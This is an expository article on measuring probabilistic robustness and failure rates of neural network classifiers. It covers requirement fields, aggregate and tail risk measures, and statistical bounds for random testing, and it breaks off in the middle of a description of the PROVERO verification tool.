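# Probabilistic robustness of neural networks and the measurement of their failure rates

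## What robustness means and why a probability is attached to it

The probabilistic robustness of a neural network is the probability that it still answers correctly when random changes disturb its input. One minus that number is the failure probability, which engineers can compare with the risk they are prepared to accept, as they do for a valve or a relay. The subject grew out of neural network research and software engineering. Neural network researchers first treated robustness as a strict requirement, with no probability involved. Software engineers assigned failure probabilities to programs, even though a program does the same thing every time it gets the same input.

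### Networks, norm balls and adversarial examples

A neural network is a function with many adjustable constants, called weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. In a classifier for handwritten digits, the input $x$ is an image of 28 by 28 pixels, represented as a list of 784 grey values between 0 and 1. The output $f(x)$ is a list of ten scores, one per digit, and the label $c(x)$ is the digit with the highest score. *PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) uses the margin, which is the winning class's score minus the score of a rival class. The label stays the same as long as the margin over every rival is above zero.

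A perturbation is a change added to the input, such as sensor noise, rounding of the grey values, or a pattern computed by an attacker. A norm measures the size of a perturbation by turning the list of pixel changes into a single length. The maximum norm takes the largest change to any one pixel, while the Euclidean norm takes the square root of the sum of the squared changes. All images within distance $r$ of $x$ make up the norm ball of radius $r$ around $x$. With the maximum norm and $r = 0.1$, the ball around an image of a 3 contains every image in which each pixel differs from the original by at most a tenth of the range from black to white. A radius means little without its norm, because a shift of 0.1 in all 784 pixels has length 0.1 in the maximum norm and 2.8 in the Euclidean norm.

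An adversarial example is an image in this ball that the classifier gets wrong, although it labels the original correctly and a person still sees a 3. Papers differ slightly on what "wrong" means. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the network's label for the perturbed image with the true label, whereas *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) compares it with the network's label for the original. The two definitions agree if the network labels the original correctly and $r$ is small enough that a 3 still looks like a 3.

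Robustness in its strict form forbids adversarial examples altogether. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, write down the two usual versions. A classifier is locally robust at an input $x$ if

$$\text{for every } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x\| \le r: \quad c(x') = c(x).$$

It is globally robust if the same holds around every input:

$$\text{for every } x \text{ and } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x\| \le r: \quad c(x') = c(x).$$

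Mangal and colleagues consider the local version too strong where nobody is attacking the network, because one very unlikely $x'$ is enough to violate it. They also consider it too weak, because it covers only the inputs that somebody picked to check, with no principle guiding the choice.

The global version fixes the second defect but is very hard to satisfy. Most real networks are expected to violate it, and if it covers all possible pixel arrays, only a classifier that gives every image the same answer can pass. This is because any image of a 3 can be turned into any image of an 8 through a long series of steps, each no longer than $r$. If no step may change the label, the 3 and the 8 must have the same label. The requirement starts to make sense when $x$ ranges over realistic images only and images of different digits are more than $2r$ apart, but no one has a formula for the set of realistic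 images.

### Where a yes or a no falls short

Checking local robustness gives a yes-or-no answer about whether the ball contains an adversarial example. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues object to both possible answers in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018).

If an adversarial example is found, the network fails the check, but the result doesn't show how badly. Two digit classifiers that both read the original 3 correctly would both fail even if one erred on a tenth of the images in the ball and the other on one image in a billion. Measuring the distance to the nearest adversarial example, called the minimum adversarial distortion, helps little. Webb and colleagues point out that this distance conveys little about how common adversarial examples are, and the two classifiers could easily share the same value. Zhao lists another worst-case problem, finding the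 perturbation that maximizes the network's error, but this also concerns a single extreme point.

Webb and colleagues give the example of a network that classifies objects in the path of a self-driving vehicle. Nobody will train such a network to perfection, so the answer to the strict question is almost certainly "no", but the manufacturer still has to decide whether the vehicle may go on the road.

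The drawback of a "yes" is that proving it can take a lot of computation. The ball around one digit is far too large to search by trial. If each of the 784 pixels could move only to the top or the bottom of its permitted range, there would already be $2^{784}$ images to try, about $10^{236}$. A proof therefore has to be derived from the network's weights. Most verified networks consist of ReLU units, which pass a positive number through unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Each unit is either on or off, and every further unit can double the number of on-off combinations that a proof may have to cover. Weng and colleagues note that finding the minimum adversarial distortion of such a network is NP-complete. No known method solves every problem of this class in time polynomial in the problem's size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

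The hardness result concerns the worst case, and verification tools have improved a great deal. In 2018 Webb and colleagues wrote that exact verification could not handle common image-classification networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes a more recent round of the annual competition for these tools. A task may consist of a digit classifier, one image, one radius and a time limit. A tool earns ten points for a correct proof or a genuine counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and gets nothing if it runs out of time. The time limits for one set of tasks may total at most six hours, enough for a hundred images at 3.6 minutes each. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, accepts convolutional networks and transformers, which the exact methods of 2018 could not verify at realistic sizes. Ladner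 and colleagues still call the verification of neural networks an open problem.

So in practice there is a third outcome, "unknown". Many tools prove a weaker guarantee that requires less computation, namely that no adversarial example exists within some smaller radius. Weng and colleagues note that early bounds of this sort could be so loose that they were close to zero, which makes them useless because such a bound holds for every network.

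Computers round their numbers, so two programs that evaluate the same network can disagree about an image that lies almost exactly on the boundary between two labels. For 2026, the organisers of the competition had to create a separate category for counterexamples that meet the output condition only to within $10^{-4}$. One such image can change the answer to the strict question of whether any counterexample exists, but it hardly affects the failure probability, because images that close to the boundary are together very unlikely under any smooth distribution of perturbations.

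Webb and colleagues conclude that most applications have some acceptable level of risk, so it is enough to show that the probability of a violation lies below it. This is convincing for inputs that arise naturally. Weng and colleagues list everyday sources of random noise, including the rounding of data, the preprocessing of inputs and disturbances from the environment. They also cite experiments in which random noise alone fooled well-known image classifiers and Google's commercial image-recognition service, so a network can fail even when nobody has chosen the noise to fool it. The argument does not hold against an attacker who can search for and find the one bad image in a billion, because the image's rarity then gives no protection. Mangal and colleagues therefore restrict their proposal to settings without an adversary.

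### Failure probabilities for ordinary software

Engineers who build reactors and aircraft faced a similar problem with conventional software long ago. Lyu's *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a handbook on software reliability, gives the standard definition of reliability as the probability that software runs without failure for a stated time in a stated environment. For a system that acts only when called on, the natural measure is the probability of failure on demand. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (2000) gives the example of the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain, for which the required probability was $10^{-3}$, or one failure in a thousand demands. For a system that runs continuously, such as aircraft flight control, the measure is the failure rate per hour.

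A program can have a probability of failure even if nothing in it is random, because the chance lies in which inputs it receives. A program that has failed on some input will fail on it every time until somebody repairs the program, but nobody knows beforehand which inputs cause failure or when the next of them will arrive. Some software experts rejected the idea of a failure probability. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes discussions thirty years earlier in which experts insisted that software fails "systematically" and that a probability of failure is therefore meaningless.

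The probability therefore depends on how people use the program, which software engineers describe with an operational profile, a list of all the system's operations and the probability of each. StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper* defines an operation roughly as a major logical task that returns control when it is complete. Musa (1999) gives the example of a telephone service that forwards calls. For a subscriber without a pager, a voice call that somebody answers has probability 0.18, one that nobody answers has 0.17, and a fax call has 0.15. The remaining operations have a combined probability of 0.50.

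If operation $i$ occurs with probability $p_i$ and the program fails on a fraction $q_i$ of its occurrences, the probability of failure on demand is

$$\sum_i p_i\, q_i .$$

Suppose the forwarding program fails on one fax call in a hundred and on nothing else. Under Musa's profile, its failure probability is $0.15 \times 0.01 = 0.0015$. In an office where 60 per cent of the calls are faxes, the same program has a failure probability of 0.006. Littlewood stresses that a reliability figure applies to a program in one particular environment, and that test results from one environment cannot be used to predict its reliability in another.

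Once trained, the digit classifier also gives the same image the same scores each time, apart from rounding, so the uncertainty again lies in which images arrive. Its failure probability therefore depends on the distribution of inputs. For a network, though, there are two distributions to choose. One describes random perturbations of a single image, and the other, the operational profile, describes the images the network receives in use. A classifier may withstand noise on clean, centred digits and still perform badly in a post office where half the digits are slanted.

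The notion of failure does not carry over so easily to neural networks. In Lyu's account, a failure is a wrong result measured against the specification, or behaviour that the user did not expect. Bishop and colleagues list a perfect oracle among the assumptions of statistical testing, meaning a check that reports a failure when, and only when, there is one. Some networks have written requirements. Webb and colleagues use one that chooses among five steering commands for an unmanned aircraft, with ten stated properties that guard against collision. But no document defines what makes an array of pixels an image of a 3. Mangal and colleagues observe that people use neural networks precisely to learn patterns that are not apparent to humans, which makes correct behaviour even harder to specify than for a conventional program.

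Local robustness avoids this difficulty because it needs no definition of a 3. The label of the original image serves as the reference for all its neighbours. This reference is reliable only as long as the perturbation leaves the digit recognisable. Also, if the reference is the network's own label, a classifier that labels a certain 3 as an 8 throughout the ball counts as perfectly robust there.

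Neural networks also lack the identifiable faults of conventional software. When a conventional program fails, the cause is a fault, or bug, which programmers can usually find and remove, and the record of repairs is evidence of the program's reliability. Littlewood shows the test history of a command and control system whose estimated mean time to the next failure rose from 289 seconds after the 40th failure to 1,054 seconds after the 130th. An error by the digit classifier comes from the joint effect of all the weights rather than from a faulty line of code. The usual remedy, further training, changes many weights at once and may cause errors on images that the network used to read correctly. Even an ordinary repair may introduce a new fault, so Littlewood conservatively advises treating the repaired program as a new one and counting only the evidence gathered since the repair. The case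 for doing so with a retrained network is, if anything, stronger.

Three papers brought probability into the study of network robustness within a few months, and Zhao's chronological table of the field begins with them. In November 2018, Webb and colleagues proposed measuring the probability that a network violates a stated property under a chosen distribution of inputs. The classical "yes", meaning that the property holds, then corresponds to a probability of zero. In December, Weng and colleagues considered the probability that a given input keeps its label under random noise. In 2019, Mangal and colleagues asked for a guarantee across the whole input distribution that when two inputs drawn from it are close together, their outputs are also close, with at least a stated probability. Work that Zhao dates to 2021 then explicitly linked robustness to operational profiles.

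## Writing robustness as a probabilistic requirement

"The network is 99.9% robust" means something different under each of the three proposals from 2018 and 2019, so nobody can test the claim without knowing what the percentage refers to.

### The fields of a requirement

A testable requirement for the digit classifier might read like this. Take a given image of a 3 and add noise drawn uniformly from the maximum-norm ball of radius 0.1. The classifier must answer "3" with probability at least 0.999, and the test must have at most a 5% chance of passing a classifier that falls short. In symbols, the requirement on the classifier is

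$$P_{X \sim p}\big(s(X) \ge 0\big) \le \theta .$$

The five fields to fill in are the property function $s$, the input distribution $p$, the radius $r = 0.1$, the allowed failure probability $\theta = 0.001$, and the certificate error $\alpha = 0.05$.

The property function turns the network's output into one number, which is zero or more exactly when the output counts as a failure. For digits, Webb and colleagues use

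$$s(x') = \max_{i \ne c}\,\big(z_i(x') - z_c(x')\big),$$

where $z_i$ is the score for digit $i$ and $c$ is the label of the undisturbed image. This is the smallest margin over any rival with its sign reversed, and a tie counts as a failure. Without a property function, a tester looking at the ten scores for a noisy image has no way to record a pass or a failure. The sign also matters. *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples* (2020) uses a function that is zero or more when the network is safe, so anyone who carries an inequality from one paper to the other without checking will certify the opposite.

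The same network can have greatly different failure probabilities depending on the noise distribution and the radius $r$. Suppose noise adds the same amount $u$ to every pixel, and a classifier misclassifies a particular image of a 3 whenever $u$ exceeds 0.09. If $u$ is uniform between −0.1 and 0.1, the failure probability is 5%. If $u$ instead follows a bell curve with standard deviation 0.03, cut off at the same limits, the failure probability is about 0.09%. With uniform noise and a doubled radius of 0.2, it is 27.5%. For noise with no hard limit, such as Gaussian noise, the standard deviation takes the place of $r$.

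A measured failure rate of 5% can't be judged a pass or a fail unless the requirement states $\theta$. The requirement must also state $\alpha$, because without it no finite test can establish whether the classifier meets the requirement. With $\theta = 0.001$, a tester might try 1,000 noisy images and see no failures, but a classifier that fails at twice the permitted rate would also pass that test with probability $0.998^{1000}$, about 13.5%. Whether that risk is tolerable depends on $\alpha$. Only a deductive certificate, proved from the weights, doesn't need a stated $\alpha$, because its $\alpha$ is zero.

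$\theta$ limits how often the network may fail, while $\alpha$ concerns the evidence that it meets that limit. More testing can lower $\alpha$ but doesn't change how often the network fails. The two are easy to confuse because both are small percentages and authors use the word "confidence" for either. Weng and colleagues report the largest radius they can certify "with confidence" of at least 99.99%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 5%. These percentages are values of $1 - \theta$, a probability over the random noise. At 75%, up to a quarter of the noisy images may fail, whereas a statistician would read 75% confidence as $\alpha = 0.25$.

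In *Robustness Margin*, Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues separate the permitted error from the uncertainty of the estimate. They fix a permitted error, such as 5%, and look for the largest radius at which the network is strictly robust on all but that share of the images it classifies correctly. Their confidence interval for this radius narrows as they examine more images, while the permitted error stays the same. To tell reliably which of two networks had the larger margin, they needed at least 200 images, or about 100 if they assumed that the radii follow a log-normal distribution.

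One can also fix the permitted failure probability and solve for the radius, as in their measure and the one used by Weng and colleagues. *Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise* (2020) similarly treats the level of robustness as a function of the permitted failure probability. The level at zero is the deterministic one, and the level at any larger probability is at least as high.

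### One input, or two inputs close together

The most general definition is the integral that Webb and colleagues introduced:

$$\mathcal{I}[p,s] = P_{X \sim p}\big(s(X) \ge 0\big) = \int \mathbb{1}\{s(x) \ge 0\}\, p(x)\, dx .$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, so the integral is the total probability of the inputs that violate the property. The distribution $p$ may cover a ball around one digit or a range of encounters between two aircraft. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) calls the integral "probabilistic vulnerability" and one minus the integral "probabilistic robustness".

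Local probabilistic robustness is the special case in which $p$ describes perturbations of a single input $x$. In the version that Zhao gives,

$$\mathrm{PR}(x, r) = P_{x' \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\big(c(x') = c(x)\big),$$

where $p(\cdot \mid x)$ produces only inputs within distance $r$ of $x$. If one perturbed the image over and over, independently each time, this is the share of perturbed images that would keep their label in the long run. Zhang and colleagues, in *PRBench*, replace $c(x)$ with the true label. Either way, the number says nothing about any other image.

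Mangal and colleagues average over pairs instead. They draw two inputs $x$ and $x'$ independently from the distribution $D$ of inputs in use, keep the pair only if the two are close, and compare the outputs:

$$P_{x, x' \sim D}\Big(\|f(x') - f(x)\| \le k\,\|x' - x\| \;\Big|\; \|x' - x\| \le r\Big) \ge 1 - \theta .$$

The vertical bar means "given that". The inequality inside is a Lipschitz condition, which limits the change in the output to at most $k$ times the change in the input. It adds a sixth field, the constant $k$, and requires outputs that are real numbers. A classifier qualifies if it outputs a list of probabilities for the labels.

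This condition limits how much the output changes, which is different from requiring the label to stay the same. Set $k = 1$ and take two images 0.05 apart in the maximum norm. If the probabilities for 3 and 8 go from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, the label flips, but the pair passes because the output changes by only 0.02. If the probability of a 3 falls from 0.99 to 0.70, the pair fails even though the label is unchanged. A requirement about labels therefore can't be substituted for one about Lipschitz pairs, or the reverse, without further argument.

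### Averages and shares over many inputs

To get from one image to the classifier as a whole, somebody has to combine the local numbers. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, average them over the data. Their total statistical robustness metric is

$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{total}} = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y) \sim D}\Big[P_{X' \sim p(\cdot \mid X)}\big(c(X') \ne Y\big)\Big],$$

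where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average, $X$ is an input and $Y$ its true label. Despite the name, it is a failure probability. Wang and colleagues describe it as the classification error under random corruption of the inputs. Zhao uses nearly the same name for the average local robustness, measured against the network's own label, so a good network scores near 0 in one paper and near 1 in the other.

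Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, count instead. An input passes if its local robustness reaches $1 - \theta$, and the result is the share of inputs that pass:

$$\mathrm{ProbAcc}(\theta) = P_{(X,Y) \sim D}\Big(P_{X' \sim p(\cdot \mid X)}\big(c(X') = Y\big) \ge 1 - \theta\Big).$$

A probabilistic robustness requirement needs two limits, one on the share of perturbations around an input that may cause failure and one on the share of inputs that may exceed the first limit.

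The difference shows up in a small example. Say that 70% of the digits a classifier receives are neatly written, 20% are slanted and 10% are faint, and that its local robustness is 1 on the neat digits, 0.999 on the slanted ones and 0.9 on the faint ones. The average failure probability is

$$0.7 \times 0 + 0.2 \times 0.001 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.0102,$$

or 1.02%. With a threshold of 99%, the neat and slanted digits pass and the faint ones fail, so 90% of inputs meet the requirement. Both figures are correct. An operator who wants to know how many noisy digits will go wrong needs the first, and someone who wants to know how many customers get a dependable reading needs the second.

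Neither figure can be calculated from the other. When 90% of inputs meet a 99% threshold, the average failure probability can be anywhere from just above 0.1% to 10.9%. It is near the low end if the passing inputs never fail and the rest fall just short of the threshold, and at the high end if the passing inputs exactly meet the threshold and the rest always fail. The share can also change abruptly with the threshold. At a 99.95% threshold only the neat digits pass and the share drops to 70%, while at a 90% threshold every input passes. The average stays at 1.02% throughout, and the faint digits account for 98% of it. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in practical networks, where a small group of fragile inputs usually accounts for most of the average.

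This can decide which network looks better. Robey and colleagues compared training methods on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with uniform noise of at most 8/255 per colour value. One network had ordinary training, and another had adversarial training, which uses images that an attack algorithm has altered.

| Measure on CIFAR-10 | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
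|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without noise | 94.38% | 84.38% |
| Average accuracy under random noise | 91.31% | 84.15% |
| Share of images at least 90% robust | 86.35% | 83.18% |
| Share of images at least 99% robust | 79.17% | 82.32% |
| Accuracy under attack | 1.25% | 47.07% |

The ordinary network is seven points better on the average but three points worse on the share at the 99% threshold. A buyer who asked only for "probabilistic robustness" could therefore get either network.

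Wang and colleagues give a medical version of the dispute. A network that reads scans might be strictly robust for 80% of patients but often make errors under scanner noise for the other 20%. They would prefer a network that withstands 95% of random perturbations overall, even if it is strictly robust for many fewer patients. This preference is sensible for random noise, but such a network could still fail nearly every time on some patients' scans, so a hospital would also benefit from knowing what share of patients this affects.

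### Measures of the tail

Everything so far counts an answer as right or wrong. Training and risk analysis often use a loss $L$, a number that grows with the severity of the error, and then there is a choice about how much weight the worst perturbations should get. Robey and colleagues use the ρ-essential supremum, known in finance as value at risk:

$$\rho\text{-ess sup}\,L = \inf\{u : P(L > u) \le \rho\}.$$

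The measure is the lowest level that the loss exceeds on at most a share $\rho$ of the perturbations. The tolerance $\rho$ plays the role of $\theta$ for a single input. The measure penalises high losses only if they occur on more than a share $\rho$ of the perturbations, and how far the loss rises above the measured level makes no difference.

Conditional value at risk averages the losses in the worst share $\rho$ of the perturbations:

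$$\mathrm{CVaR} = \inf_{a}\Big\{a + \tfrac{1}{\rho}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(L - a,\, 0)\big]\Big\}.$$

It penalises both the frequency and the size of the losses in that tail, and ignores how the losses below it are arranged. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *PRASS*, object to this and propose entropic value at risk,

$$\mathrm{EVaR} = \inf_{\zeta > 0}\;\frac{1}{\zeta}\,\ln\frac{\mathbb{E}[e^{\zeta L}]}{\rho},$$

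in which every perturbation contributes and the exponential gives large losses by far the most weight. At the same tail share, the essential supremum is never above the conditional value, and the conditional value is never above the entropic one. Some papers index these measures by the tail share and others by one minus it, and *PRASS* mixes the two conventions, so it is safest to check which one a formula uses before putting in 0.05. Here $\rho$ is always the tail share.

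To show what affects each measure, suppose that 90% of the perturbations of one image give a loss of 0, 9% give a loss of 1 and 1% give a loss of 10, and let $\rho = 0.05$.

| Measure | Losses 0, 1 and 10 | Worst loss raised to 100 | Zero losses raised to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.19 | 1.09 | 0.64 |
| ρ-essential supremum | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Conditional value at risk | 2.8 | 20.8 | 2.8 |
| Entropic value at risk | 7.7 | 76.8 | 7.8 |
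| Maximum | 10 | 100 | 10 |

Conditional value at risk reflects a tenfold increase in the worst loss, but the essential supremum does not, because that loss affects only 1% of the perturbations. The entropic measure responds to the bulk of the perturbations, as its proponents argue, but only barely in this case. It mainly pushes the figure close to the maximum.

These measures also apply to plain right-or-wrong scoring. If $t$ is the local failure probability, the essential supremum is 1 when $t$ exceeds $\rho$ and 0 otherwise, so its average over inputs is the share of inputs that exceed the threshold. *It begins with a boundary* (Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues, 2023) links conditional value at risk to the function $\min\{t/\rho, 1\}$, which rises linearly up to the threshold and then stays at 1. With $\rho = 0.01$, the three kinds of digit give an average of 0.10 under the essential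 supremum and 0.12 under conditional value at risk. The average is 0.25 under the entropic measure, because the slanted digits score about 0.75 even though their failure probability is only a tenth of the threshold. This stricter measure may suit a designer who wants a wide safety margin. None of the three averages is a failure probability, so multiplying one by the number of digits processed does not predict the number of errors.

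Zhao notes that any of these measures can replace the inner average in the total metric. They can be used in certification as well as in training. *Risk-Averse Certification of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) builds conditional value at risk into certificates for networks whose weights are random.

### Cases on which the definitions disagree

If a classifier always labels a particular 3 as an 8, that input has a local robustness of 1 against the network's own label but 0 against the true label. Such a classifier also satisfies the pair condition, because an output that never changes meets it for every $k$. When Wang and colleagues moved from single inputs to whole networks, they switched to the true label so that a trivial network that always gives the same wrong answer would not meet the requirement.

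Using the true label also has a drawback, because the result combines errors the network makes without noise and errors that noise causes. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, the adversarially trained network misclassifies 15.62% of images without noise and 15.85% with it, an increase of only 0.23 percentage points. The ordinary network's error rate rises from 5.62% to 8.69%, or about three points. Accuracy under noise alone doesn't show this difference. Kielhöfer and colleagues exclude misclassified images, which isolates sensitivity to perturbations, but anyone who uses the margin then has to report the ordinary accuracy with it.

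Wang and colleagues also list the option of comparing the network's answer with the true label of the perturbed image. This would be the right comparison if the noise were strong enough to turn a 3 into something a person reads as an 8. Few testers can use it, because the perturbed images usually have no labels.

Bungert and colleagues found the reverse of the robustly wrong case. A classifier can misread the original image but read nearly all its perturbed versions correctly if the original sits in a thin spike of the wrong region. As long as the spike's share of the ball is at most $\rho$, the formulation of Robey and colleagues does not penalise the network for this image. Measured against the network's own label, the same image has a local robustness close to zero, since almost every neighbour receives a different label. Bungert and colleagues repair the definition by penalising an input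 if the network misclassifies it or if it misclassifies too many of its perturbed versions. A written requirement can do the same by including a separate clause that requires the correct answer on the undisturbed input.

A failure probability of exactly zero does not prove that no adversarial example exists. Under a continuous distribution, each point has probability zero, so one adversarial example in the ball leaves the failure probability at zero. Robey and colleagues make the same point about losses, noting that the essential supremum can be lower than the true maximum because it ignores sets of probability zero.

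For most networks this gap is narrow. If the scores vary continuously and a rival digit scores strictly higher at one image, it also scores higher in a small region around that image, and uniform noise gives every such region a positive probability. The exception is an exact tie, which can exist even when the failure probability is zero. The gap is much larger when the distribution leaves out part of the ball. Noise that only changes the brightness of the whole image moves along a single line through 784 dimensions, and everything off that line has probability zero, including images an attacker could easily produce. Anyone who treats a failure probability of zero as proof of robustness should first check which perturbations the distribution can generate.

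The pair condition applies only to pairs of inputs that are close together, and two images drawn at random almost never are. If every pixel were independent and uniform between 0 and 1, two pixel values would lie within 0.1 of each other with probability 0.19, and two whole images would do so with probability $0.19^{784}$, or about $10^{-565}$. Real digits are far more alike than that, but two people's handwriting will still differ by more than 0.1 in some pixel practically every time. The procedure that Mangal and colleagues propose for checking their condition rejects sampled pairs that are too far apart, so on images it would reject nearly every pair. The remaining pairs would be near-duplicates, and similar outputs on those are little evidence of robustness to noise. If $D$ is a finite collection in which no two images are close, the only pairs left are of an image with itself, and every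 network passes on those.

With five input numbers instead of 784, the same calculation gives about one close pair in 4,000, which is workable. The condition therefore suits controllers with a few sensor readings better than image classifiers. Local definitions avoid the difficulty by adding noise to an input to create a neighbour, rather than relying on sampling a similar input by chance.

Finally, a failure probability counts all failures alike. For example, a car's pedestrian detector A might miss a pedestrian once in 10,000 images and report one who isn't there once in 100, while detector B makes each mistake once in 1,000. B fails less often, on 0.2% of images compared with 1.01% for A. But if a miss is assigned a loss of 100 and a false alarm a loss of 1, B's expected loss per image is 0.101, compared with 0.02 for A.

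Webb and colleagues suggest that the input distribution could reflect how damaging the various violations are. This changes the ranking as intended, but the distribution no longer describes the inputs the network meets, so the result is not a frequency that can be checked against operating records. Wang and colleagues leave the distribution alone and put the severity into a general loss function. This is cleaner, but the limit must then be in units of loss, and someone has to justify the figure of 100. A third option is to write a separate requirement for each kind of failure, with its own property function and $\theta$. The detector might be allowed one miss in 10,000 images and one false alarm in 50. Detector A would pass and B would fail, and both limits could be checked by counting.

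## Estimating and certifying by random testing

A tester can check such a limit by drawing random inputs from the stated distribution, running the network on each, and counting the violations. If $k$ of $n$ inputs violate the property, the estimate of the failure probability is $\hat p = k/n$. Statisticians call this simple Monte Carlo estimation, and six of the fifteen methods in Zhao's table of estimators use it. The tester needs to run the network but doesn't need to see its weights.

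The estimate varies from one sample to the next. If the digit classifier fails on one noisy image in a thousand, a test with 10,000 images will typically find between 7 and 13 failures. Five failures in a test of this size could come from a network whose failure probability $p$ is within or above a limit of $\theta = 0.0005$, so the tester needs an upper bound on $p$ as well as an estimate.

### From a count to a bound

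The Clopper–Pearson bound comes directly from the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each possible count. It is the value $u$ that solves

$$P\big(\mathrm{Bin}(n,u) \le k\big) = \alpha .$$

If the true failure probability were above $u$, the chance of seeing $k$ or fewer failures would be less than $\alpha$. Software usually computes $u$ as the $1-\alpha$ quantile of the beta distribution with parameters $k+1$ and $n-k$. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) uses this form.

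Two general inequalities give bounds that a tester can work out by hand. Hoeffding's is

$$u = \hat p + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}} .$$

The Chernoff bound, in a common simplified form, limits the chance of an estimate that is too low by $\eta$ to $e^{-n\eta^2/(2p)}$. Solving for $p$ gives

$$u = \hat p + L + \sqrt{L^2 + 2L\hat p}, \qquad L = \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{n} .$$

The table shows all three for 10,000 noisy images and $\alpha = 0.05$, together with the normal approximation (Wald interval) taught in introductory statistics.

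| Failures in 10,000 | Clopper–Pearson | Chernoff | Hoeffding | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.030% | 0.060% | 1.22% | 0% |
| 5 | 0.105% | 0.142% | 1.27% | 0.087% |
| 5,000 | 50.83% | 51.76% | 51.22% | 50.82% |

Hoeffding's margin is the same for every failure count because it is based on the largest possible variance, which occurs at $p = 0.5$. It is close to the exact Clopper–Pearson bound near $p = 0.5$ but about forty times too large when there are no failures. The Chernoff margin shrinks with $p$ and stays within a factor of two of the exact bound for rare failures. For pass-or-fail results, Clopper–Pearson is the best of the three at every count, though it is slightly conservative because counts are whole numbers.

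The normal approximation gives the lowest numbers, but they are wrong too often. If $p$ is one in 10,000, a test with 10,000 images finds no failures 37% of the time, and the approximation then puts the upper bound at zero. Its error rate is therefore at least 37% instead of the intended 5%. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for evaluating control policies learned by trial and error, rejects the approximation for this reason and uses Clopper–Pearson, whose error rate never exceeds $\alpha$ at any sample size.

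The bootstrap, which draws new samples from the observed results to see how much the estimate varies, has the same weakness. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) uses it for volume estimates and gets intervals less than one percentage point wide on most tasks with 2,000 samples. The method works for proportions of moderate size, but if a sample contains no failures, every resample contains none either, and the interval has zero width.

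Hoeffding's inequality remains useful because it applies to the average of any independent quantities between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a classifier assigns to a label. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) averages such outputs over random noise and allows either Hoeffding or Clopper–Pearson intervals.

### Runs without a failure

For a network that hardly ever fails, the most common result is no failures at all. The exact bound then reduces to one line. A network with failure probability $\theta$ gets through $n$ independent runs without a failure with probability $(1-\theta)^n$. Requiring this to be at most $\alpha$ and taking logarithms gives

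$$n \ge \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln(1-\theta)} .$$

For small $\theta$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, this is close to $3/\theta$. At 95% confidence, 2,995 runs without a failure support $\theta = 0.001$, about 3 million support one in a million, and about 3 billion support one in a billion. Raising the confidence takes far fewer extra runs than lowering the limit. Reducing $\alpha$ from 5% to 0.001% raises the number of runs needed for $\theta = 0.001$ from 2,995 to 11,508, while dividing $\theta$ by ten multiplies the number of runs by ten.

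For noise around a single image, the three tests take 9 seconds, two and a half hours and 104 days at 3 milliseconds per run, a typical speed for a large image classifier on one graphics processor in 2020. Rarer failures require other methods, such as multi-level splitting, which steers the sampling towards them.

The rule can also reject good networks. One that fails at half the permitted rate of 0.001 gets through 2,995 runs without a failure only 22% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, a network would need a failure rate almost sixty times lower than the limit. A tester can reduce this problem by running a longer test and deciding beforehand to allow a few failures. With about 10,500 runs and up to five failures allowed, the first network passes 57% of the time, and a network above the limit still passes at most 5% of the time.

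### PROVERO

Deciding whether $p$ lies below a limit can require far fewer runs than estimating $p$ precisely. If a classifier misreads 30% of noisy images and the limit is 10%, a few dozen images are usually enough to fail it. Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, used this fact to build a tool called PROVERO. The user supplies the limit $\theta$, a tolerance $\eta$ and the error chance $\alpha$, and the tool answers "Yes" or "No". Its soundness condition is

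$$P(\text{Yes}) \ge 1-\alpha \ \text{ if } p \le \theta, \qquad P(\text{No}) \ge 1-\alpha \ \text{ if } p > \theta + \eta .$$

If $p$ lies between $\theta$ and $\theta+\eta$, either answer is acceptable. A "Yes" is therefore evidence only that $p \le \theta+\eta$, which can be much weaker than $p \le \theta$. In one of their main experiments, Baluta and colleagues set $\theta = 0.0001$ and $\eta = 0.001$, so a "Yes" rules out only failure probabilities above 0.0011, which is eleven times $\theta$.

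The obvious way to meet the condition is to estimate $p$ to within $\eta/2$ and compare the estimate with $\theta + \eta/2$. Baluta and colleagues use the Chernoff bound to show that this takes $12\ln(1/\alpha)/\eta^2$ samples. With $\theta = 0.1$, $\eta = 0.001$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, that is over 55 million samples, or more than 1,083 hours of computing at 70.9 milliseconds per sample. The number is large because it grows with the square of $1/\eta$ and because the formula allows for any $p$ up to 1. It is also partly due to the choice of inequality, since Hoeffding's inequality gives 9.2 million samples for the same decision rule.

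PROVERO replaces this single test with a series of cheaper ones. Each compares two trial values $a < b$ and draws

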